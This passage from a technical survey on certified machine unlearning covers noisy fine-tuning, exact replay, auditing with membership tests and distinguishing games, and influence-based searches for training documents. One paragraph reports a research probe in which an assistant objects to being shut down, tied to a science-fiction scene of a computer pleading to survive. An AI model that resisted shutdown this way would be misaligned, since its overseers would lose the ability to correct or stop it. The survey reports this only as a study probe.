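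Mu and Klabjan instead added noise of 0.01. At that noise level, Balle and Wang's lower limit gives an ε in the tens of millions for a half rewind. Mu and Klabjan acknowledge that they got reasonable accuracy only at very high ε, and that in this range ε is just a relative measure of privacy.

The constant L is another weak point because it appears inside the exponential (1 + ηL)^T. Doubling L in the hospital experiment would raise this value from about 1,700 to 2.8 million. Mu and Klabjan estimated L from 100 random perturbations of the final weights, which could easily miss steeper regions that training passed through. Their appendix also gives the ratio for L upside down, though this may be a misprint. They used large minibatches instead of the full-batch steps the theorem requires.

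Rewinding did better as a practical method. The other experiment trained a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights to classify photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female, then deleted about 2% of the data by removing every photograph of some of the people. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other.

| Model | AUC on deleted people | AUC on test images |
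|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Retrained | 0.946 | 0.984 |
| Fine-tuned on the retained set | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| Rewound 44%, no noise | 0.952 | 0.982 |
| Rewound 44%, noise of 0.01 | 0.929 | 0.962 |

The 44% rewind took 2.06 hours, compared with 4.57 hours for the original training. Without noise, the resulting model came close to the retrained model on both measures, while ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the model's performance on the deleted people. Adding noise lowered test AUC by about two points and did not produce a meaningful ε.

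Mu and Klabjan also tried rewinding on Mistral-7B, a language model, after fine-tuning it with LoRA. They removed the mathematical tasks from the fine-tuning data and scored the model's answers to those tasks by their overlap with reference answers. Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint and training for one epoch lowered the score from 0.158 to 0.101, and retraining from the off-the-shelf model lowered it to 0.094. Training for one epoch from the final weights lowered it to 0.104, so rewinding helped only slightly. They report no certificate for this test.

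### Fine-tuning with noise

Koloskova and colleagues start from the finished weights and need no saved checkpoint. They first shrink the weight vector to a length of at most C₀ if it is longer. Each fine-tuning step then uses retained data only:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(clip(gₜ) + λθₜ) + Gaussian noise,

where gₜ is the gradient, clip shortens it to a length of at most C₁, and λ sets the weight decay. After enough noisy steps to meet the privacy budget, ordinary fine-tuning on the retained set repairs the accuracy. This cannot weaken the guarantee, because it uses no deleted data.

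Clipping replaces the smoothness assumption. In Rewind-to-Delete, a small gap between two runs could produce very different gradients, and L limits that difference. Here a gradient step has a length of at most ηC₁ however irregular the loss is, so the gradients can push two runs apart by at most 2ηC₁ per step. The runs begin at most 2C₀ apart. Without weight decay, T steps are enough for an (ε, δ) certificate if the noise per step has variance

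σ² = 9 ln(1/δ)(C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T).

The certificate compares noisy fine-tuning of the original model with the same fine-tuning of a retrained model. Adding steps reduces the noise needed in each step until the number of steps, T, reaches C₀/(ηC₁). Weight decay can reduce the required noise further by pulling the two runs together.

Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the data with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The networks had about 4,000 weights for MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, their method reached 40% accuracy in 10 epochs, compared with 18 for retraining, and 50% in 23 epochs, compared with 30. With the small network on frozen ResNet-18 features, it reached 85% on CIFAR-10 about 10% sooner than retraining, and 60% on CIFAR-100 in 32 epochs, compared with 34. In those last two tests, the certificate covers the complete model only because the frozen part was trained on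 public data.

These savings probably did not come from the original model. In the CIFAR-10 run that Koloskova and colleagues plot, the weights start with a length of at most 20, and weight decay halves them at each of 30 noisy steps, to a length of about 0.00000002. The clipped gradient steps can add at most 0.2, while the noise has a length of about 40. Their simplest baseline usually shrinks the weights to a length of 0.1, adds noise with a length of about 137, and fine-tunes. It still reached the accuracy targets 16% to 41% sooner than retraining. Almost nothing of the trained model can have survived this, so the speed-up probably came from the noise being a good starting point, or from tuning the settings for each computing budget.

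Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, explain why noisy fine-tuning cannot both keep a model's accuracy and be much faster than retraining. Its certificate holds for any starting weights, including random ones. If the procedure fails to reach a given accuracy 5% of the time from the trained model, then at ε = 1 it can fail at most about 14% of the time from random weights, plus a tiny allowance for δ. The same number of steps would therefore usually train a new model to that accuracy from scratch. The argument applies to any method with this kind of guarantee, but not to Rewind-to-Delete, whose proof relies on the two runs sharing a starting point. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test, noisy fine-tuning cut the accuracy of ViT-Tiny, a small transformer, from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps did not restore it.

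They propose adding noise to one block of weights at a time and replacing the worst-case starting distance, 2C₀, with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. When they deleted one CIFAR-10 class, the edited model had 83.4% test accuracy, compared with 86.1% for a retrained model. The deletion took 0.85 minutes, while retraining took 46.

The certificate is then only as reliable as the estimated distance. Dolgova and Stich estimated it from ten pairs of runs with matching random choices. Even if all ten distances fall below the chosen limit, an assessor can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of pairs would exceed it. To make the certificate unconditional, the assessor would have to add that failure probability to δ, which Dolgova and Stich set at 10⁻⁵. They say a developer should repeat the estimate when the kind of deletion changes.

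### Exact replay of a language model

The largest exact deletions use no noise. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) records a training run in enough detail to repeat it without the deleted examples. Each deleted example leaves an empty slot in its minibatch, and everything else stays the same, including the random seeds and learning rates. The loss has to be a sum over examples, because an empty slot would change the weight of the other examples in an average.

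After a random 5% deletion, replaying the training of Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, produced weights and optimiser state that matched a separate run of the same reference procedure bit for bit. Replay was also exact for Llama 3.2 1B after 400 of its 4,000 fine-tuning examples were deleted. This achieves ε = 0 relative to retraining with the same random choices, but only for the recorded stretch of training. The log does not cover the pretraining that both models had already undergone.

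Replay has to start from a checkpoint saved before the model saw the first deleted example. If 400 deleted examples are scattered randomly through one pass over the data, the first appears on average 0.25% of the way through, so the developer has to repeat nearly all of the training. Replay saves much computation only when all the deleted examples appeared late in training.

In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and certify only a small part of a language model. They freeze Llama 3.2 3B and train a linear classifier on its features, with 3,073 weights per output. Training only the classifier restores a unique minimum, so they can bound the distance to the exact retrained classifier, but the certificate does not cover the language model's three billion parameters.

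### What each route requires

| Route | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Records needed from training | Largest model in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | None about the loss | ε = 0 | None beyond the retained data | Limited only by computation |
| Sharded retraining | Requests do not depend on the model's outputs | ε = 0 relative to sharded training | Each example's shard and slice, and the checkpoints | ImageNet classifiers |
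| Differential privacy | A limit on the size of the forget set | (ε, δ), weaker for larger forget sets | Clipping, sampling and noise settings | Small network on a frozen ResNet-18 |
| Rewind-to-Delete | Smooth loss, bounded gradients, full-batch descent | (ε, δ) | One checkpoint, initial noise and the constants | ResNet-18, at very high ε |
| Noisy fine-tuning | None about the loss | (ε, δ) | None | ViT-Tiny, where accuracy collapsed |
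| Noise in blocks | The estimated distance to the retrained model is right | (ε, δ), if the estimate holds | Settings to repeat matched training runs | ResNet-18 |
| Exact replay | Same software and hardware | Identical weights to the replay reference | Full log and an early checkpoint | 2.8 billion parameters |

### What an outside auditor has to see

All of these guarantees assume that the developer ran the stated procedure. To check a replay, an auditor needs the starting checkpoint, the forget set, the order of the data, and the exact software and hardware. Abdullah X's log stores the seed, learning rate, step number and error checks in 32 bytes per minibatch, or 32 megabytes for a million minibatches, plus a separate list of example identifiers. The developer should commit to the data and log before any deletion request arrives, for example by publishing a cryptographic hash. The auditor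 can then repeat the run and require an exact match, since any tolerance leaves room for forging.

For sharded retraining, the auditor must confirm that the deleted example was in only one shard and that retraining started from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on that example. Noisy methods are harder to audit because the noise has to stay secret. Anyone who knows the random seed can subtract the final noise, and the certificate then no longer protects the deleted data. Rewind-to-Delete also leaves the developer with a checkpoint trained on the deleted data, and the certificate for the released weights does not cover that checkpoint. The auditor must therefore be someone the developer can trust with these secrets, or the developer must supply a cryptographic proof that reveals none of them.

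A proof that the deletion procedure ran supports the claim about the model's history, but it does not show that the procedure's assumptions were true. Even a perfect record of Rewind-to-Delete would give a wrong ε if the value of L were wrong. A proof about the weights bounds their distance from a specified retrained model. It requires an exact definition of that model, and it cannot show which data the developer used.

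Zhao and colleagues show why a developer may need both. Their linear classifier solves a system of equations that the software updates after each deletion. Rounding errors build up in the stored equations, so a classifier can solve them almost perfectly and still be too far from the retrained one. In a stress test, a check of only the stored equations approved nearly all the classifiers that were too far away. Their own check approved none of them, though it initially certified only 4,838 of the 7,293 classifiers that were close enough. They also found that no set of weights in the bfloat16 format could meet one of their tolerances, so a model in that format would have missed it even if the computation had been recorded perfectly.

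Some recent evidence of deletion establishes neither how a model was trained nor what its weights retain. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) offer language model providers an audit score that measures how much less probability the edited model assigns to the deleted text than the original model did. If an unlearning method doesn't separate deleted text from retained text enough, they train the model further to increase the separation. They tested models of up to eight billion parameters and got high scores for every method. But a score that the provider has trained the model to achieve is weak evidence that the data are gone. In the complete system, the original model still drafts every answer, and the edited one only helps decide which drafts to reject.

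## Testing an edited model for traces of deleted data

A certificate can be invalid because the developer made a false assumption about training or deletion, or a mistake in the code that implements the procedure. A test examines the model that the developer releases. Suri, Zhang and Evans note in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024) that a proof has to cover every possible dataset and often gives a loose bound. A test measures the risk for one model and one dataset, but only against the attacks that someone has tried.

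Finding a trace is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one. Suppose a judge identifies 30% of edited models and mistakes 5% of retrained models for edited ones. The certificate's inequalities then require e^ε to be at least about 30/5 = 6, so ε is at least about 1.8, and a claim of ε = 1 with a tiny δ is false. If a judge does no better than chance, that result sets no upper limit on ε, because a better judge might have succeeded.

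### Membership inference

The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides tests into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that measure how far its weights are from a reference model's. Distance between weights proves little by itself, as the forging argument showed. The most common behavioural test is membership inference. In the simplest version, the tester computes the model's loss on a record and, if the loss is low, guesses that the record was in the training data, because models usually fit their training examples better than new ones.

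Testers often report the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training record above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so many testers treat a value near 0.5 on the deleted records as a sign that the deletion worked. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that approximate deletion methods need to be tested with strong attacks and by comparison with a retrained model, because these methods often have no formal guarantee.

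### Telling the edited model from a retrained one

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, turn that comparison into a game:

1. The judge chooses a training set. A challenger trains a model on it and gives the judge that model, along with full descriptions of the training and deletion procedures.
2. The judge chooses the forget set.
3. The challenger edits the original model, trains another from scratch without the forget set, and presents the two in random order.
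4. The judge has to say which is the edited model.

The judge sees the weights in the white-box version and can only query the models in the black-box version. A deletion method passes if no efficient judge can do noticeably better than chance.

Brimhall and colleagues played this game with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They tested three heuristic methods, which have no formal guarantee, and the certified method of Zhang and colleagues. For each setting they ran 128 trials with different random forget sets. The judge was right more than 60% of the time at every forget-set size and did better as the sets grew. When the forget set was a whole class of images, the judge was always right.

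Many of the heuristic methods failed because the edited model fit the deleted images worse than a retrained model would. The judge could usually pick out the edited model by its lower membership score. The exception was a method that shrinks the weights most closely tied to the deleted images, once it had to delete more than 30 of them. A retrained model still recognises most deleted photographs, as in the CIFAR-10 test by Wu and colleagues, so a model that fails on them stands out. A deletion method should therefore match a retrained model's score rather than minimise the score.

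For the certified method, the judge measured how much each model's predictions differed from the original model's on slightly noisy copies of 1,000 deleted images. This identified the edited model in every trial, at all five levels of noise the method added, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. As the method added more noise, the edited model's predictions moved further from the original's. They started out closer to the original's than a retrained model's predictions were and ended up further away. The two distances should match somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01, where this score would be much less useful, though a judge could still look for another one.

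These results are consistent with the certificate. The certificate compares two noisy models, but the retrained models had no added noise. The judge also had the original model, which the certificate's inequalities don't account for. In any case, the budget was so loose, with ε in the hundreds of millions at a noise of 0.001, that it permits perfect detection. Even against noisy retrained models, 128 correct answers out of 128 would show only that ε is above about 1.9. The experiment still gives a concrete example of how weak such a budget is. Brimhall and colleagues accept that a certificate with a tight enough bound may be a reasonable alternative when the attacker lacks the original model.

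They also prove that if training is random, a deletion method with no random choices of its own can never pass. The judge can run the method on the original model and see which of the two candidates matches the result. This rules out any edit that applies an influence estimate or a Newton step without noise, however accurate the edit is. Brimhall and colleagues also put Zhang and colleagues' method in this group, but they seem to overlook the noise that method adds at deletion.

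### Checking the test on a model known to be clean

The reliability of a membership test depends on the unseen records it uses for comparison. Gulati and Wunder check those records first by running the test on models retrained without the deleted data. They fine-tuned two language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same base models without 200 of those records. They accept a membership test only if its average AUC on the retrained models is between 0.45 and 0.55.

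With ArxivMIA, a collection of scientific abstracts, the AUC was about 0.47 for both models, so the test was usable. With BookMIA, a collection of book excerpts, it was 0.122 for Llama and 0.257 for Qwen, so even a perfect deletion would have failed the test. The BookMIA comparison records came from different books than the deleted records, chosen because the base model had probably not seen them in pretraining. Fine-tuning on the 800 retained records presumably made the deleted ones easier to predict too, since they came from the same pool. When Gulati and Wunder compared the deleted records with unused records from that pool, the AUC for Qwen rose to 0.523. They chose this fix after seeing the problem and tried it only on Qwen.

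The next step is to measure how much a model changes when nobody deletes anything. Gulati and Wunder express the change in loss on the forget set as a fraction of the change that retraining causes.

| What they did to the model | Change, ArxivMIA | Change, BookMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned again on the same data with new random choices | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Trained further on 200 new records | 0.132 | 0.063 |
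| Retrained without the forget set | 1 | 1 |
| Retrained, then trained further on the new records | 0.911 | 0.947 |

Random variation between runs is tiny here, but a routine update can look like a small amount of deletion. An auditor who tests a model after such an update could credit the deletion method with a change the update caused.

An edited model then has to meet four conditions at once:

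- The membership AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The loss on the forget set rises by at least half as much as under retraining, while the loss on the retained set changes by no more than a fifth of that amount.
- Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rises by at most 10% on both retained and unseen records.
- The editing run finishes without numerical failure.

Retraining passed in all three runs with Llama on ArxivMIA. Gulati and Wunder tried many settings of three approximate methods, and none passed. One method alternates between worsening the fit to the forget set and training on the retained set. Another, NPO-RT, uses a bounded penalty for the forgetting part. The third, SCRUB, trains a copy to match the original on retained records and diverge from it on deleted ones. The test is lenient because a method only has to cover half the distance to retraining, so an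 assessor can learn more from these failures than from a pass.

The membership test alone would have led to a very different conclusion. In four of seven settings, the alternating method brought the average AUC close to chance, but it also raised perplexity on retained records by a factor of between 13 and 49 million. The test could not distinguish deleted records from unseen ones because the models had lost most of their ability to predict any records.

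Gulati and Wunder offer no formal guarantee, and they do not conclude that the three methods always fail or that the results carry over to larger models. Three runs are too few to establish statistical equivalence, and the 0.45 to 0.55 band is a working tolerance they fixed in advance. Even when the AUC is near chance, a stronger attack might succeed. Their retrained models took fewer training steps than the originals (150 instead of 186), which may explain some of the difference between them.

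Membership scores can confuse whether a model still reflects a record with whether somebody can tell that the record was deleted. The change in loss on each record between the original and the retrained model distinguished deleted records from retained ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. The retraining was exact, so this result does not indicate a faulty deletion. Even a very good detector produces many false alarms when deletions are rare. If it catches 95% of deleted records and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and one record is deleted for every 100 kept, only about half of the flagged records were actually deleted.

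### Proving deletion without revealing it

A provider has the model from before and after the edit, and can use the difference as evidence for the person who asked for deletion. Tiwary and colleagues base their audit score on this difference, but outsiders may also be able to see it if it is large. The researchers studied this conflict by testing eleven deletion methods on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, with Llama models of one, three and eight billion parameters.

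The provider's score measures how well the drop in probability between the two models separates deleted answers from retained ones. The attacker sees only the edited model's written answers and looks for refusals and repetitive text. The test compares answers about deleted authors with answers about other invented authors who were never in the data. This attacker had no detectable advantage against retrained models at any of the three sizes.

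The table gives results for five of the methods on the largest model after a tenth of the authors were deleted. The last column is the share of expected content that appeared in answers about retained authors.

| Method | Provider's AUC | Attacker's AUC | Retained content recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.76 | 99% |
| WGA | 1.000 | 0.76 | 98% |
| UNDIAL | 1.000 | 0.50 or below | 49% |
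| Gradient ascent | 0.623 | 0.52 | 28% |
| CEU | 0.797 | 0.53 | 11% |

No method did well on every measure. RMU, which redirects the model's internal activations, and WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent, gave the provider clear evidence and preserved the knowledge the model was meant to keep, but the attacker could often spot the deletion. UNDIAL, which trains the model towards altered output probabilities, satisfied both provider and user on secrecy and proof but lost half the content it was meant to keep.

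Tiwary and colleagues then trained the weaker models further to widen the provider's gap. On the three-billion-parameter model, this raised the attacker's advantage (the distance of the AUC from 0.5) from 0.10 to 0.30 for gradient ascent and from 0.11 to 0.26 for CEU. A filter meant to hide the gap again rejects the original model's drafts when the edited model assigns them a much lower probability. With this filter, the advantage was between 0.11 and 0.15 for all eleven methods.

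That is an improvement for most of them, but it isn't zero. The main leakage score, which averaged 0.997 on the same model size, doesn't show this because it counts any AUC below 0.5 as perfect protection, even though an attacker can reverse guesses that are wrong more often than chance.

The extra training is also meant to produce a gap of six natural-log units per word piece, at which the edited model gives the deleted text about 400 times less probability per piece than the original did. That target is not based on what a retrained model would do. A judge in the distinguishing game who could measure these probabilities might easily recognise the edited model. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained the weights might use the gap to extract the deleted data, so the method is unsuitable for models whose weights are public. They tested only attackers who see the answers, and leave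 attacks that adapt to the defence for later work.

### Looking inside the model

A model can stop expressing information that its internal activations still contain. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked for such information with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations for a piece of text and predict whether the text belongs to the forget set. They trained one probe on the original model and one on the edited model, and pushed the two to make the same predictions. The accuracy that remains under this constraint estimates residual knowledge, their term for the information that both models share about which texts were deleted.

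Residual knowledge is measured in bits. A yes-or-no label with even odds contains one bit, and a guess that is right 86% of the time provides roughly 0.41 bits. On TOFU, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had 0.41 bits of residual knowledge after gradient ascent, 0.26 after a bounded version of gradient ascent, and 0.08 after RMU. A model retrained from scratch on the retained set had 0.002. Models from two other families gave similar figures. The retrained model is an important control because probes might succeed just by recognising that the deleted texts concern different authors.

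Residual knowledge also correlated with the success of two attacks that recover deleted information. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 across the three model families, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a strong membership test. This is decent evidence that the probes measure something that matters in practice.

The estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is enough to reject a deletion, but a low one may only mean that a linear probe missed the information. A value near zero therefore cannot serve as a certificate, although Goel and colleagues suggest at one point that it could. Elsewhere they say that their method gives no certified guarantee. Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same method. RMU had the least residual knowledge of the five methods they compared, but in the TOFU results above, its answers were among the easiest for an attacker to recognise.

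### Whether a near-zero influence score shows deletion

An obvious shortcut would be to recompute the deleted record's influence on the edited model and accept the deletion if the result is close to zero. The simplest version uses self-influence, which measures a record's effect on its own loss:

∇ℓ(z, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

The formula gives a number for any record, whether or not the model trained on it. If the record is absent, the number describes the effect of adding it to the training data, which should be large for an unfamiliar record. In the five-number problem, the self-influence of the 10 is 6² = 36 in the original model, where θ = 4. Retraining without the 10 deletes it correctly, but θ falls to 2.5 and the self-influence rises to 7.5² = 56.25, further from zero.

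Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, found the same pattern in deep networks. In ResNet-18 classifiers trained on 25,000 images, the self-influence of training images fell in a narrow range around zero, while unseen images could have very large values. They built a membership test that labels an image as training data when its score is near zero and the model classifies it correctly. The test correctly identified 99.9% of training images and 90.0% of unseen ones on CIFAR-100, and 100% and 55.3% on CIFAR-10. An auditor who took near-zero scores as proof of deletion would therefore wrongly conclude that nearly every training image had been deleted.

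Well-fitted examples have small scores because their gradients are close to zero. With the usual classification loss, the gradient at the output for the correct label has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. Self-influence depends on the square of the gradient, so if p rises from 0.5 to 0.999 and nothing else changes, the score falls by a factor of about 250,000. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this a low-loss penalty, which can make influence methods overlook very important examples.

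One remedy, from *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), scales every gradient to length one before computing the score. This helps to rank examples that a model fits well, but it discards the size of the effect, which a deletion test needs. If H is the identity matrix, the renormalised self-influence of every example is 1, whether or not it was deleted.

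Self-influence may not be a reliable sign that a record was in the training data. Suri and colleagues computed it with exact Hessians for small networks trained on purchase records, and it did no better than the plain loss, with an AUC of 0.531 for both. They used the raw score, without Cohen and Giryes's range around zero or check on the predicted label, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

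The case for using influence as one part of a test is stronger. Suri and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the shape of the loss near a minimum, that the best possible membership test for a network trained on random minibatches needs access to the weights. Their own test includes a term that compares a record's influence with the combined influence of all the other training records. The five-number problem shows why this helps. At θ = 4, the gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 6, which exactly cancels the 10's gradient of −6, a strong sign that the model was trained on the 10. At θ = 2.5, they add up to zero. At θ = 2.8, where the influence estimate leaves the model, they add up to 1.2, so some of the 10's effect remains.

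On the purchase records, this fuller test had an AUC of 0.703. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 13.7% of training records, compared with about 1% for the plain loss. The test requires all the other training records, which an attacker is unlikely to have but an auditor working with the developer normally would. However, the networks were very small, and the one trained on the purchase records had a single hidden layer of 32 units.

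Another way to use influence is to prepare the test before training. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) proposes altering some training records so that the model misclassifies a chosen test example. If the developer later removes those records, the model should classify the example correctly. The data owner can check this easily, but the test covers only records altered in advance, and an edit that corrected the label in some other way would also pass.

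Any test that relies on the deleted record's gradient would miss the red-tagged 10 from the earlier example, because that gradient is zero as long as w stays at 7.5. Comparing losses with a retrained model would detect it, because the edited model's loss on the 10 is zero and the retrained model's is about 28.

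## Auditing a language model for unwanted knowledge

A deletion test starts from a list of the deleted records, but a developer who wants to remove knowledge from a model often has no such list. If a model can explain how to make a virus more infectious, or repeats a false story about someone, the documents it learned this from are somewhere among hundreds of millions of others. Training-data attribution can help find them. An assessor then has to judge whether the search found enough of them, and whether the model could infer the same thing from the remaining data.

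### The steps of an audit

1. Write probes, which are test questions that a model should be able to answer only if it has the knowledge.
2. Estimate the influence of each training document on the model's answers to the probes.
3. Remove the documents with the highest scores.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the rest. Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, so this is normally a smaller one.
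5. Give the probes to the new model and to two controls of the same size. One control trains on everything, and the other trains after the removal of equally many random documents.

Tests for unwanted knowledge are easy to get wrong. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on a multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons, so a model that knew nothing about the subject could appear to know a good deal. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never sees the options together and its score depends on the probability it assigns to each answer separately.

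Comparing a filtered model with a control trained on all the data can show whether filtering removed knowledge only if the control passes the probes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried medical exam questions on models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters. The models trained on all the data did too badly for the questions to show whether filtering had worked.

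### The first searches at scale

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first paper to compute influence estimates for large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied this way was an image model with 300 million parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC to approximate the curvature, and processed dozens of probes together to compute each training sequence's gradient only once. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the training data, typically about ten million sequences of 512 tokens. They checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response rather than against retrained models.

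No single sequence mattered much. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight probes they plotted had a sequence above 1. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the probe. Removing that 1% would leave about half of the positive influence or more, even if the estimates were exact and added up perfectly. (Grosse and colleagues call this a crude measure and suspect that it understates the concentration.)

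The kind of document that ranked highest changed with the size of the model. One probe was an assistant's objection to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences, such as a news item about a government with no right to "continue existing", merely shared short strings of words with the probe. For the largest model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. This is a problem for step 4 of the audit, because the documents that matter to a small model may not matter to a large one. However, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites a finding that training data tend to affect small and large models in correlated ways.

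Grosse and colleagues also found that a sequence had significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. If a probe names France and asks for its capital, "The capital of France is Paris" could score highly while "Paris is the capital of France" scores close to zero. An auditor should therefore also write the reverse probe, which names Paris and asks which country it is the capital of.

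### Finding the documents behind a fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with eight billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text (160 billion tokens), then searched the whole training set for the passages behind 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient, corrects it for curvature and scales it to length one. They compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, and with Gecko, which compares the meanings of texts.

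The table shows how often at least one of the top ten passages supported the fact, as judged by another language model. It also shows how much the probability of the right answer rose, on average, after one extra training step on a top-ten passage.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
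| Gradient comparison, not scaled | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradient comparison, scaled to length one | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model's answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact.

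That counts in favour of influence estimates, but the second measure shows the effect of training a model on a passage again at the end of training, while an audit must estimate the effect of never having trained on it. The two effects can differ for well-known facts, because passages that a model already fits well have small gradients. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts than for moderately common ones.

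In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues compared facts with skills. They ranked five million documents by their influence on two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and searched the top 500 for the answer to each question. They found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one.

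Those figures are low, but the method didn't necessarily miss the source in all the other cases. The five million documents were a sample of the training data, so the source may not have been among them. The models also got half of the factual questions wrong, and the larger model's questions were more obscure. On the other hand, some of the documents that contained the answer were in Spanish or Portuguese, and an English keyword search could easily have missed them.

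For mathematical questions, by contrast, the answers almost never appeared in the top 500 documents, even though Ruis and colleagues found many of the intermediate results elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents instead showed how to solve that kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 always included code or formulas for calculating it. A developer who wanted to remove this skill would have to remove the explanations of the method, because deleting worked answers to the test questions would probably achieve very little.

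### A controlled test of what the search recovers

Neither experiment used retraining to establish which documents had taught the model a given fact. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published an evaluation meant to do this. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property. They then kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so that the removed sentences were very likely the source of the difference. Finally, they checked whether influence estimates ranked those sentences highly.

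The experiments used GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The properties studied were four grammatical constructions and a large set of facts, such as which country a city is in. For each fact, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one, unless that entity appeared at least 30,000 times in the corpus.

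Sindlinger and colleagues compared three estimators against a BM25 baseline: TrackStar, K-FAC, and GradSim, which simply compares gradients. Each search ranked a sample of five million sentences by how much more they supported the correct test sentence than an incorrect one. The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, using the best of the three estimators and the largest training sets.

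| Property | Correct and incorrect test sentences | Best influence estimate | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
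| Facts, mixed public-domain corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same kind | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest overall. BM25 found the reflexive pronouns perfectly because the two test sentences differ only in the words "himself" and "herself". It did poorly on facts partly because subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels out Paris, leaving only France to search for. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone.

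Most of the other high-scoring sentences shared something with the test item. For reflexives, a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has a pronoun that refers back to the subject but isn't reflexive. For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some expressed the same relation for a different pair, such as another country and its capital. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to length one, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

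All of these may help an auditor understand why a model gives an answer. They are less useful for deciding what to delete, because removing every sentence that mentions France would also damage much else that the model has learned.

The facts were also surprisingly hard to remove. The filtered model still answered correctly on more than half of the facts the full model had learned, despite the removal of almost every sentence that linked the two entities. On the mixed corpus, the full model had learned about 113 of the 601 facts with enough support in the text, and the filtered model failed on 52 of those. On Wikipedia, it failed on 261 of about 660 learned facts. The filter probably missed some sentences that used another name for an entity. The test also offered a fixed list of possible answers, so a model could sometimes guess correctly.

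These experiments used one random seed and fairly small models, and the researchers chose properties because they seemed to depend on particular sentences. Recovery could be worse for knowledge that a model learns by combining many sources.

### Why removing explicit statements may not be enough

One of Chang and colleagues' probes was about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema. TrackStar's top-ranked passage did not mention his language, but it gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which a model could guess Dutch. A developer who deleted every sentence about his native language would have left that passage in place.

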